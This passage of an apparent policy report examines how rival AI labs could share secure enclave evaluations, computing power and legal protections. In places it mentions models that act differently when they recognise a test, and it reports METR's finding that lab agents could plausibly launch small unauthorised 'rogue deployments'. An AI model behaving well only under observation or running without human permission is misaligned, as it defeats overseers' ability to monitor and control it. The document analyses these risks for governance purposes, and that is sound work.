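5. Each side reads the other's code. Either may black out trade secrets, provided that a program confirms the hidden parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out.
6. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down. The key to its memory disappears with it.

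Before all this, each side can give the other a fake model or fake questions to use while writing its code.

In 2026, Google let two outside organisations test one of its products, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model from the previous year (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that develops standards for AI audits, used unreleased questions from the industry group MLCommons about weapons, cyberattacks and other hazards. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own questions about harmful content in a local context. OpenMined, a non-profit, wrote the software that coordinated the tests. Its article *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that neither tester saw the weights and that Google saw neither the questions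 nor the answers.

Google's pilot was a black-box test because it used ordinary questions and answers. A model that recognises tests could therefore have behaved well only because it was being tested. A tester could also submit a program that examines the model's activations and reports only how often the model appears to treat a prompt as a test. This would give the tester the benefit of white-box access while revealing little more than a score.

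### Size and speed

Early enclaves were very slow for this work. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran a compressed Llama model with eight billion weights in an enclave on ordinary processors, and it produced 1.84 tokens a second. An uncompressed version on an unprotected graphics chip produced 202. At those speeds, a test that needs 100,000 tokens of output takes about 15 hours in the enclave and eight minutes on the graphics chip.

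Nvidia's recent graphics chips have their own protected mode. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that a model with 229 billion weights lost about 1.5% of its speed in this mode on four chips and 3% on eight. Badly configured software raised the loss to between 30% and 40%. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, measured losses of 13% to 27% on a newer chip, though changes to the software recovered much of the lost speed. Employees of companies in the confidential-computing business wrote both papers. Even a 27% loss would stretch a ten-hour test to only about fourteen hours.

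Model size is a bigger obstacle. Google's pilot used a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and would need at least 25 of those chips. Eight of the larger chips that Asad and Grunseid used hold about 1.5 terabytes in total, which is too little unless the lab compresses the model. Trask and colleagues say their next step is to use clusters of many machines, so nobody has yet shown that a tester can examine the largest models this way.

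The human steps also take longer than the computation. In 2024, UK AISI, Anthropic and OpenMined tried an earlier version with five test questions and GPT-2, an old public model. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the test took 28 minutes with everyone on one call, including 71 seconds for the transfer and computation. Lawyers and code reviewers would need far longer if real secrets were at stake.

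### What could still leak

The protection depends on the company hosting the machine and the chip's manufacturer not working together to break it. In the pilot, Google owned the model, hosted the machine and ran the service that checked the enclave's signature. Some of Google's code was also too hard to convert into a form AVERI could inspect. AVERI knowingly accepted this, but a competitor with valuable test questions probably wouldn't.

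*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) showed that someone with physical access to the machine and less than $1,000 of equipment could forge an enclave's proof of what it was running, including for Nvidia's protected mode. Intel and AMD do not promise that their products will stop such attacks. The lab and the tester should therefore use a data centre run by an independent company they both trust.

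Software mistakes can also undermine the security of a sound chip. Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's enclave system and found 28 issues, eight of them serious (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026). In one case, the system loaded settings after hashing its software, so a malicious insider could have added code that the hash didn't cover. Large clusters have further weaknesses. Yin and Wang found that a customer can't yet verify the software that controls the network between chips, and the timing of messages between machines might reveal something about a model's design.

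Even the agreed results carry some information. A score with 1,000 possible values can convey at most about 10 bits. A dishonest tester who used the score to smuggle out weights would need 1.6 trillion runs to copy a trillion 16-bit weights, but could learn how many layers the model has in a single run. So although the weights are safe from being copied this way, the lab still has to read the tester's code and limit the number of runs.

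### Fixing which model was tested

A test is of little use if the lab later releases a different model under the same name. The lab can reduce this risk by publishing a hash of the weights file at the time of the test. Any change to the weights would change the hash, and the file is far too long for anyone to guess from its hash.

However, a customer who can't see the model file can't calculate its hash, so they have to trust the lab to run the model it tested. Schnabl and colleagues solve this with a second enclave. The first runs the test and signs a statement that links the hashes of the model and the test to the score. This statement goes into a public log. The second enclave serves customers and loads only a model whose hash matches the tested model's. Each answer comes with a signed statement that the tested model produced it.

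A harmless repair also changes a model's hash as much as a dangerous one, so the lab would have to repeat the test or have someone vouch for the change. Schnabl and colleagues used an enclave to certify that a compressed model came from a particular original, but the two may not behave alike. Their compressed Llama answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version. A hash of the weights also doesn't cover filters or built-in instructions, which can change how a product behaves, so the lab would need to hash those files too.

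### Secondees and neutral examiners

To answer some questions, auditors must read documents and interview staff. A test in an enclave can't reveal whether a lab ignored an alarm, or whether its training accidentally rewarded deception. Casper and colleagues suggest secure rooms at the lab, where auditors can work with the full model but can't take it away. They compare this to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear sites.

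Financial auditors already work under similar terms. They sign confidentiality agreements, and US law restricts their conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues argue that a lab's auditors may leak less than its employees, because labs regularly recruit researchers from one another. A secondee who later joins a competitor would cause the same problem, so the contract should include a waiting period if local law allows one.

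An examiner can also see the evidence and publish only conclusions. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission) but couldn't have made them very hard to shut down.

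The companies could remove their own non-public information but had no right to approve the final report. This gave METR more independence than it had in earlier work. However, any company could withdraw without the public finding out, so readers can't tell whether another company took part and left. METR also admits that it needs good relations with the companies and left out some unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor central to its assessment.

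An examiner can at least show readers which conclusions rest on private evidence. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report, it asked the company more than two dozen questions and tried to mark each place where the answers or other private material influenced its judgement, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026).

### What would satisfy a competitor?

UK AISI, METR and Apollo don't build competing models, so a lab can safely give them deeper access than it would give a rival. The lab would be wise to limit a rival to queries, perhaps with some safeguards relaxed as in 2025, and to enclave tests that return only agreed scores. It might also let the rival fine-tune a model already on sale, but it should keep raw reasoning, activations and its premises off limits.

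The competitor also has to believe the results. A government can question an examiner in private and may have legal powers to demand more information. Anthropic would have only METR's published conclusions about OpenAI, and METR deliberately avoided inviting comparisons between companies, which are probably what a competitor would most like to see. Anthropic would have more reason to believe a test it had written itself, run in an enclave on a machine that OpenAI didn't control.

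Bucknall and colleagues note that the Open Skies Treaty lets the observed country inspect the aircraft before takeoff to confirm that it carries only the agreed sensors. OpenAI could similarly have a neutral examiner read Anthropic's test code before it ran. Both companies would then receive the score and a hash of the model.

Even with the hash, OpenAI could submit a weaker model than its best one. For a released model, customers could check the hash if OpenAI served the model from an enclave. For a model that only OpenAI's staff use, Anthropic would need an examiner inside OpenAI to confirm that the company had submitted the right file.

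## Could rivals share computing power?

Only one lab can use a given chip-hour, and frontier labs are short of chips. That makes compute the least natural thing for them to pool, even though they already rent huge amounts of it from one another.

### Why labs have few chips to spare

A lab that lent chips to a competitor would probably have to cancel some of its own experiments. Anthropic was rationing its subscribers before it began renting computing power from SpaceX in May 2026. Use between 5am and 11am Pacific time counted more against a customer's allowance than use at other times, according to *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab* (Alderson, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development.

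Labs might lend each other chips in quiet hours. Suppose two labs each need 100,000 chips for customers at busy times and 60,000 at quiet times. Separately, they need 200,000 in total. If they are never busy at the same time, 160,000 can serve both, but if their busy hours coincide, sharing doesn't reduce the total. Alderson thinks demand for Claude peaks when Europe and the Americas are both at work, and OpenAI's customers probably keep similar hours. Labs can also use their spare chips for their own research instead of lending them.

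Requests for chips also reveal a lab's plans. A partner who learns how many chips a lab has booked, and for how long, can estimate the size of its next training run and guess roughly when the model will appear. In its prospectus, the document a company files before first selling shares to the public, Anthropic warned investors that its cloud suppliers, which also compete with it, could "gain insight" into its computing needs or put their own needs first (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

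### Rivals already rent from each other

The prospectus also gives unusually exact figures for Anthropic's supply deals. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and Forlini gives the SpaceX total. OpenAI has no public filing, so its figures come from its announcement of the Amazon deal and from a tally of contracts, AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026). Huxiu's *SpaceX与Anthropic和谷歌签署超700亿美元算力租赁协议，年化收入达260亿美元* (2026) describes Google's contract with SpaceX.

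| Supplier | Customer | What they agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Anthropic | At least $121.3 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 |
| Amazon | Anthropic | At least $110.0 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Microsoft | Anthropic | At least $44.9 billion, November 2026 to June 2033 |
| SpaceX | Anthropic | Up to $120.5 billion, through 2029 |
| Microsoft | OpenAI | $250 billion |
| Amazon | OpenAI | $38 billion, later enlarged by $100 billion over eight years |
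| Oracle | OpenAI | About $300 billion |
| SpaceX | Google | $920 million a month, October 2026 to June 2029 |

Every supplier here except Oracle also develops its own models. OpenAI also plans to buy Google's AI chips, according to The Information's *OpenAI, a Longtime Nvidia Customer, Plans to Buy Google’s AI Chips*, though the terms are unknown. The Information's *How SpaceX’s AI Unit Turned Itself Into an AI Cloud Firm* reports that SpaceX discussed leasing capacity to Microsoft over the summer.

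The amounts aren't strictly comparable, because some are minimums and others are ceilings. The list is also incomplete. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found 18 relationships, only four of which both sides had named. For example, Anthropic's prospectus doesn't mention the network company Akamai, to which Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion.

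SpaceX rents computing power to Anthropic even though it owns xAI, which develops the rival Grok models. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* announced that the company would use all the capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. SpaceX had wanted to train Grok there. According to iFeng's *SpaceX对外出租AI算力内幕曝光* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, SpaceX tried to link Colossus 1 to two other sites more than ten miles away, but the ageing network caused delays. Colossus 1 also mixed several generations of chips. Machines in a large training run have to stay in step, so the fastest chips had to wait for the slowest. SpaceX decided it would earn more by renting out the data centre.

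Anthropic and xAI didn't need to trust each other much for Anthropic to rent xAI's former chips. According to Huxiu, xAI had been training its own coding model on Claude's answers, and after Anthropic cut off its engineers, they kept getting access through personal accounts and an intermediary as late as mid-May. Anthropic was renting the chips by then.

A supply contract can survive this kind of quarrel because it fixes the price and capacity in advance and sets the terms for ending it. Anthropic's original contract with SpaceX was worth $1.25 billion a month, and either side could end it with 90 days' notice (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026). Elon Musk said SpaceX might need the capacity back if compute became very scarce. By November Anthropic was paying about $3.1 billion a month (Kitson, *Musk turns to selling rivals compute as AI efforts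 stagnate*, 2026). Anthropic's contract with Amazon is much harder to leave, since Anthropic can cancel only if Amazon seriously breaches it and doesn't fix the breach.

Members of a pool would have to settle the same questions by committee and reopen them whenever one member wanted more chips.

### How a cloud keeps tenants apart

Cloud companies separate their customers at several layers. On an ordinary server, a program called a hypervisor creates virtual machines and stops each one from reading another's memory. Each customer's traffic travels on its own virtual network. Storage software encrypts files, often with keys that the customer controls. The provider also wipes a machine's memory before giving the machine to another customer.

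Large AI customers usually rent whole servers, so competitors' programs don't run on the same chips at the same time. The biggest customers can rent a whole building, as Anthropic did in Memphis.

The provider's own employees are a separate risk. Amazon's Nitro system moves networking and storage onto dedicated cards, and Amazon says its staff cannot log in to the servers that run customers' programs. An enclave can add protection.

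These measures protect a customer's files, but they can't hide how many chips the customer rents, how much electricity those chips draw or when the customer asks for more chips. Anthropic's warning to investors was about this kind of information. A shared facility could reduce the problem if its operator had no models of its own.

### Reserving chip-hours for safety researchers

In the simplest design, labs would not pool the computing they use for their own work. Labs and cloud companies would instead donate a fixed number of chip-hours to academics and to testers such as UK AISI and METR. An independent panel would choose the projects, because a lab that chose them could turn away its critics.

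A small version of shared computing already exists. UK AISI launched its Alignment Project in July 2025 as a £15 million programme for outside researchers, including up to £5 million in Amazon cloud credits.

A lab could promise computing power to a rival and then not deliver it, as OpenAI reportedly did with its own staff. In July 2023 the company pledged a fifth of the compute it had secured so far to a new team working on how to control AI systems more capable than people. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed people, that the team had never received that much and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests for chips. By then OpenAI had disbanded the team.

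A donor to a shared allocation should promise a set number of hours each month on a named type of chip, and let the panel see the usage records. Credits in dollars are a weaker promise because the provider also sets the prices. Labs could make the donation cheaper by reserving the right to interrupt jobs at short notice. This could work for many evaluations because they consist of separate runs that a tester can repeat.

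This compute would suit interpretability research on open-weight models, tests of training methods and many evaluation runs. It wouldn't be enough to train a frontier model, but safety researchers rarely need to do that. Like a grant from the AI Safety Fund, it wouldn't include access to closed models.

### Public supercomputers

In a second design, governments own or subsidise a facility and several firms use it. The best-known American example is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), though it mainly serves researchers rather than AI firms. The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched it as a pilot in January 2024. Nvidia contributed $30 million in technology and support, Microsoft offered $20 million in cloud credits, and OpenAI and Anthropic gave some researchers access to their models.

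Researchers and teachers at American institutions apply for computing time, and reviewers judge their proposals. By September 2025 the pilot had served more than 400 research teams. NSF then invited bids to run a permanent operations centre, offering up to $35 million over five years. A federal task force had recommended $2.6 billion over six years for the full resource.

NAIRR's machines are far too small for frontier training. Vista, a Texas system available to researchers through the pilot, has 600 of Nvidia's GH200 chips, while OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips. Horizon, a larger machine that NSF planned to open in Texas in 2026, was to have about 4,000 newer chips. Frontier labs donate to NAIRR, so they wouldn't gain any computing power from it.

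Europe wants to build on a larger scale. On 30 July 2026 the EU invited bids for up to seven AI "gigafactories", with total investment of €30 billion. But only about €1 billion was committed, according to *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026). The EU hopes to raise more than €10 billion in public money, including from member states, and another €20 billion from private investors, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*.

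None of the gigafactories exists yet. The European Commission wants each to have about 100,000 advanced chips, which would be close to the size of Astra's training cluster. Europe already has public supercomputers such as Germany's JUPITER, which has about 24,000 GH200 chips. According to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026), JUPITER ranks among the world's ten most powerful machines, and a second system of its class is due in 2027.

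ServerNews' *EuroHPC запускает тендер на строительство до семи ИИ-гигафабрик в Евросоюзе* (2026) reports that the gigafactories would be open to public bodies and private users in the participating countries. But Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) quotes the tender's description of a "predominantly industrial, market-driven model". Under that model, a private operator would presumably sell most of the computing time, while public agencies would allocate the share bought with public money.

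One frontier run might fit in a finished gigafactory if a single lab had the whole site for several months. The start-ups and universities that Europe wants to help would then have to wait. Taxpayers might also object to subsidising firms that can afford their own chips.

### A joint cluster for frontier training

The most ambitious design is often called a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. CERN's 25 member states pay roughly in proportion to national income, and committees of scientists judge proposed experiments. Few member states could have built CERN's largest collider alone.

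Proposals for an AI version vary widely. In 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposed a European institution costing €30 to €35 billion over its first three years. Later that year, the European Commission began a €107 million pilot called RAISE, which grew out of similar ideas but mainly supports scientists who use or study AI. In 2023 Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, the only body in the world that would be allowed to develop the most advanced AI. That plan would replace competing labs, so it is closer to a merger combined with a ban than to a pool. Nobody has built a joint training cluster for rival frontier labs.

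The comparison with CERN is weakest on money. Countries built CERN together because they couldn't afford its machines separately, but the leading labs already pay for their own computing. Anthropic has $70.7 billion of obligations, mostly for computing, due in the 12 months after September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The European proposal would spend about half as much over three years.

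A joint cluster could still let each lab do a larger run than it could alone. Suppose four labs contribute 100,000 chips each. They could give every lab a quarter of the chips all year, but then they would gain little beyond a discount for bulk buying. Or each could have all 400,000 for three months. Both plans give each lab the same number of chip-hours:

100,000 chips × 12 months = 400,000 chips × 3 months

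With the second plan, a lab could in theory finish a year's training in three months. But the last lab would wait nine months to start, and its competitors might release better models in the meantime. That lab would also need other chips to run its experiments and serve its customers while it waited. The members would therefore have to bargain over who releases a model first, and they would have to reveal their plans in order to bargain.

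SpaceX's trouble in Memphis suggests that labs couldn't simply connect the data centres they have. They would probably need one new site with matching chips and fast links. Agreeing on the chips would be difficult because the labs' software differs. Anthropic can move work among chips designed by Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, but only with software that took "years of significant investment" to build, according to its prospectus.

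| | Reserved allocation | Public facility | Joint frontier cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who allocates time | An independent panel | A public agency, or an operator that sells part of it | The member labs, by contract |
| Who pays | Labs and cloud companies | Taxpayers, often with private investors | The member labs, perhaps with governments |
| Current status | Small credit schemes | NAIRR's pilot; bidding for European gigafactories | Proposals only |
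| Would frontier training fit? | No | Not at NAIRR; perhaps in a whole gigafactory | Yes, if the members could agree on a schedule |

### What 0.1% of the spending would buy

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $740 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to the upper figures that Fortune published in October. A reserved allocation of 0.1% of that spending would be $740 million.

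That is about 74 times the $10 million that the AI Safety Fund started with, and more than 18 times the roughly $40 million that the charitable funder Open Philanthropy set out to award in 2025 in one of the largest rounds of grants for technical safety research.

The amount of computing it would buy depends heavily on the price. Google's contract with SpaceX covers about 110,000 chips and related equipment. At 730 hours a month, the cost per chip-hour is

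$920 million / (110,000 × 730) ≈ $11.50

This is nearly six times the $2 assumed earlier for Astra's training run. Google may be getting newer chips, and it signed the deal during a shortage. Owning chips would also cost less than renting them.

| Price per chip-hour | Chip-hours for $740 million | Chips running all year | Share of Astra's estimated training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 370 million | About 42,000 | 128% to 171% |
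| $11.50 | 64 million | About 7,300 | 22% to 30% |

Even the smaller amount is very large for safety research. Epoch AI gave each model 3,000 chip-hours to invent a training method, so 64 million chip-hours would be enough for more than 21,000 experiments of that size. For Google, $740 million covers only 24 days of its SpaceX contract.

The $740 billion includes spending on things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses and servers for ordinary cloud customers. If AI accounted for three-quarters of the total, 0.1% of the AI spending would be $555 million. Adding OpenAI's and Anthropic's payments for compute to the total would count some of the same chips twice, because cloud companies build many of these data centres to rent to the two labs.

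Safety researchers probably couldn't use this much compute at first, because the field is small and chip-hours can't be used to pay salaries. The companies could start with a hundredth of a percent, or $74 million, and spend some of it on engineers who help researchers run large experiments.

### Objections to a shared cluster

Labs would reasonably worry that a joint cluster would help weaker firms catch up. If members got equal time regardless of what they paid, the lab with the fewest chips would gain the most. Dividing time in proportion to contributions would avoid this subsidy, but a small lab could still do a bigger run than it could alone. A lab with enough money can already get some of that benefit by renting computing power, as Anthropic did when it rented Colossus 1 and immediately raised its customers' limits. SpaceX accepted helping a direct competitor of Grok in return for the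 rent. Stronger labs in a pool would also want something in return, and it isn't obvious what a weaker one could offer except money.

A joint cluster would also be a tempting target because it would hold several labs' unfinished models. A fire, power failure or successful attack could stop all of their training at once. Commercial clouds already carry some of this risk, because Amazon and Microsoft supply both OpenAI and Anthropic, but the cloud companies can spread the work over many sites. A single frontier training run is much harder to spread, as SpaceX found. A reserved allocation would be less attractive to thieves if researchers used it mostly for open-weight models. Tests of closed models would need separate, better-guarded machines.

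Competition law makes planning a joint cluster harder still. To decide how much to build, the members would have to estimate how many chips each would need, when, and at what price. Competition authorities are wary of rivals sharing cost and capacity plans, because firms that know each other's plans can more easily keep prices high without an explicit agreement.

The labs could send their forecasts separately to an independent operator, which would add them up, order the chips and tell each lab only its own share and price. If only two labs took part, either could subtract its own forecast from the announced size of the cluster to learn the other's. Having more members would make this harder, but a lab could still guess a lot about the others from a timetable that showed when it couldn't use the machines.

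A reserved allocation needs much less of this information. Each company could pledge chip-hours to the panel without telling its competitors how many chips it owned or when it planned to train its next model. If every donation were set at 0.1% of capital spending, the amounts could be calculated from the totals that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta already report to investors.

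## What legal protection and what kind of organisation would a pool need?

A joint training cluster would raise more competition-law problems than most other kinds of pooling, but the Sherman Act applies to every agreement between rival labs. American courts condemn a few kinds of agreement outright, such as price-fixing, as "per se" violations. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A private plaintiff who wins can collect three times their loss, so company lawyers take even small risks seriously.

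| What labs share | What a court might worry about | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about incidents and jailbreaks | Reports that also reveal prices or launch plans | Low |
| Clues about distillers | Several labs refusing the same customer | Low for the clues, high for joint bans |
| Tests and results | A standard that shuts out a smaller competitor | Low to moderate |
| Safety research | An agreement to stop competing on research | Low |
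| Compute | Exchanges of cost and capacity data | High |
| Joint limits on release | Competitors agreeing to sell less | Very high |

An agreement between labs to limit releases may break antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers whose members refused to discuss prices until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Court wouldn't consider whether competition was bad for safety, because it thought that was an argument for Congress. Just Security likewise warns that public-safety arguments do badly even under the rule of reason.

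### What the 2026 bill would protect

On 23 July 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced an antitrust safe harbour for AI companies, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*. It would let companies exchange information or "assistance" about certain risks, and also let them agree to delay or limit the release, use, training or testing of AI. Both kinds of cooperation would have to address at least one of six risks:

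1. China, Russia, Iran or North Korea steals, distills or develops AI in a way that seriously threatens national security.
2. AI substantially helps someone make a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
3. AI disrupts critical infrastructure, with serious effects on security or public health.
4. AI substantially weakens the ability of the people responsible for it to monitor, contain or shut it down.
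5. AI improves itself or other AI in a way that makes one of these dangers likely.
6. AI is open to unauthorised access that would create one of these dangers or benefit one of the four countries.

The list leaves out many everyday harms, such as flattery, invented facts and ordinary fraud. It also doesn't cover an American start-up that distills a model to build a harmless product, so labs couldn't use the exemption to defend a joint ban on such a company.

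The labs must act for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk, and the bill defines that phrase to mean that no more than "an insubstantial part" of the action serves other purposes. This test could be hard to meet. If three labs stopped a Chinese distiller, a plaintiff could argue that protecting the labs' revenue was a substantial part of the purpose, and the bill doesn't explain how a court should separate that aim from protecting national security.

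A company that receives information must use it for security and have reasonable internal controls to limit other uses. If it breaks this rule, it loses its exemption, but the company that sent the information in good faith keeps its protection.

To use the exemption, a lab must show that it more likely than not acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose. The exemption is therefore a defence that the lab raises after somebody sues, and a cautious lawyer might still hesitate, though less than without it. The exemption also covers state antitrust laws that are consistent with federal law, because it borrows a definition that includes them. It wouldn't bind the European Commission or Britain's competition authority.

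Before a joint delay begins, the companies must send the Justice Department's antitrust chief a written notice describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They don't have to wait for a reply. The department must keep the notice from the public, so customers might never learn why a model was late.

The attorney general could still ask a court for an injunction ordering the labs to stop. The court could grant it even if the labs had proved their good faith, as long as the government showed that the labs' action would probably increase the covered risks overall. An administration that feared losing ground to China could make that argument against almost any pause.

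The sponsors' announcement, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), focuses on Chinese espionage and doesn't mention delaying releases. It says the bill rules out price-fixing, boycotts and dividing up markets, but in the bill's text those bans apply only to exchanges of information and assistance. For joint delays, the main safeguards are the exclusive-purpose test, the notice and the injunction.

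The list is also shorter than the one in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, on which the sponsors modelled the bill. The older law does not protect exchanges of customer lists or plans for future competition, and the new bill omits both exclusions. The reason is practical, since labs can't compare suspicious accounts without discussing customers, or coordinate a delay without discussing plans. But those are also the exchanges that competition authorities most want to examine.

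### Three examples

If Anthropic discovered a jailbreak that made both its own model and OpenAI's explain how to culture a dangerous virus, it could send OpenAI the prompts under the exemption, because they concern biological weapons. OpenAI's safeguards team could use the prompts to train a filter, but the company would need controls to keep them away from staff working on unrelated products. A jailbreak that only makes a model swear wouldn't qualify for the exemption, but labs could probably share it anyway, since doing so would hardly restrain trade.

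A shared test environment is a less clear case. The bill's definition of assistance includes software, hardware, data and staff, so Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could build a simulated network together to measure hacking ability. The legal risk would arise if one of them also used the network to train a better coding product, because that second purpose might be more than insubstantial. The labs could reduce this risk by having an outside body run the network and return only scores. An agreement not to release any model that failed the test would limit releases, so the labs would have to notify the Justice Department first.

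A joint cluster for training commercial models would almost certainly fail the exclusive-purpose test, even if the members did some safety research on it. The members would also need to discuss costs, and the bill doesn't protect exchanges of cost information. They would have to defend the cluster under ordinary law by showing that it let them build something they couldn't build separately. A cluster that only ran tests for covered risks would have a much better claim to protection.

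### Has Congress passed it?

Supporters tried to attach the exemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. On 15 September one person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that lawmakers had added it to the bill, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Two days later, Gold (2026) wrote in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators "had secured" the exemption earlier in the year. The past tense and the word "sought" in the headline suggest that they had since lost it.

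These accounts may describe different stages of the same bill. By mid-October the full House had passed its version, but only the Armed Services Committee had approved the Senate's (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The two chambers have to agree on one text, and they often drop provisions in the process. On 12 November, Democrats were still trying to remove an unrelated technology measure (Ioanes, 2026, *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*). As of early December, no public report confirmed that the final text included the antitrust exemption, so labs can't rely on it.

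The future of the 2015 law is also in doubt. It exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange technical signs of cyberattacks and ways to block them, and it shields them from some other lawsuits over sharing this information. Congress let the law lapse at the end of September 2025, revived it that November and has since extended it temporarily. The current extension runs to 11 December 2026.

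The 2015 law probably covers a warning about a software flaw like the one in Artifactory. It would be much harder to apply to one about a biology jailbreak or a model that hides its reasoning. If the law lapses again, labs will lose protection for their most ordinary security work, whatever happens to the new bill.

### Do labs need a new law?

According to the bill's supporters, the problem starts when an engineer at one lab finds a flaw that probably affects a competitor's model and asks a company lawyer for permission to call someone there. The lawyer can't answer quickly because antitrust analysis depends on the details, and the engineer goes back to other work. Just Security adds that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share antitrust enforcement, made the problem worse in late 2024 by withdrawing their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors.

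Much of the evidence for this comes from private remarks by lab employees, which outsiders can't check. The Frontier Model Forum director's testimony to Congress in June is firmer evidence. Companies might also blame antitrust law for a silence that suits them commercially. Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI supports the bill partly for this reason, arguing that companies would "lose the excuse for staying silent".

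The history of cybersecurity somewhat helps the supporters' case. In 2014 the federal antitrust agencies found that legal advice was making companies reluctant to share information about cyber threats with competitors, and issued a statement to reassure them. Congress still thought a law was necessary and passed one 20 months later, partly because a statement from federal agencies doesn't stop private plaintiffs or states from suing. But legal protection doesn't guarantee sharing. A government programme for automatically exchanging threat information under the 2015 law shrank sharply between 2020 and 2022, according to the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security.

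OpenAI's global policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company saw no need for an antitrust waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety. He compared the work to airlines helping each other on safety, according to Claims Journal. The three companies had already been talking for several weeks, so it would have been hard for him to say that the talks required a waiver. His position is still reasonable for warnings and common tests, but it is less convincing for a joint delay.

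Some antitrust practitioners argue that companies should use existing legal routes. A company can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter saying whether the department would challenge it, or ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, partners in a joint research venture can notify the government of their agreement. Courts must then judge the venture under the rule of reason, and a successful plaintiff normally recovers only its actual loss instead of three times that amount.

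Just Security objects that reviews often take months and that the notification route suits formal contracts better than urgent calls between engineers. That is a good reason not to seek approval for each warning, but the labs could ask for one letter covering a permanent exchange, as a company did in 2014 for a platform to share cyber threats. The agencies can also move faster when they want to. During the pandemic in 2020, they promised to answer some requests within seven days. A shared test environment would have a formal contract anyway, so its members could use the notification route.

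Officials and some senators suspect that the largest AI companies want an antitrust exemption to protect themselves from competition. In October the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360 (*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. Two Senate Republicans had criticised antitrust exemptions for AI companies in September, according to the blog post *Smackdown for AI companies seeking ‘antitrust exemption’* (Mark, 2026).

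A joint slow-down could help the companies that agreed to it. If three labs all postponed their next models, each could sell its current one for longer without fear of being overtaken by the others, and would spend less on computing. The public might also gain if the new models were dangerous, but outsiders would have trouble telling whether a slow-down served the public or only the labs, especially with the notice hidden from them. A slow-down would also give companies outside the agreement time to catch up, so the charge that it protects incumbents isn't always right.

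The moat argument is much weaker as an objection to sharing warnings. A small company loses nothing when Google tells OpenAI about a way to extract instructions for growing a virus from a model, and it gains if someone passes the warning on to it. Congress could therefore enact the half of the bill that covers information and assistance, and debate joint delays separately. The bill's supporters would lose something, because they also want joint limits on release as a defence against distillation.

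### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed an American standards body for the most capable models. He wanted the body to be running by the end of the year. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that labs would at first show it their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Kobie's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* reported that once the body's tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States.

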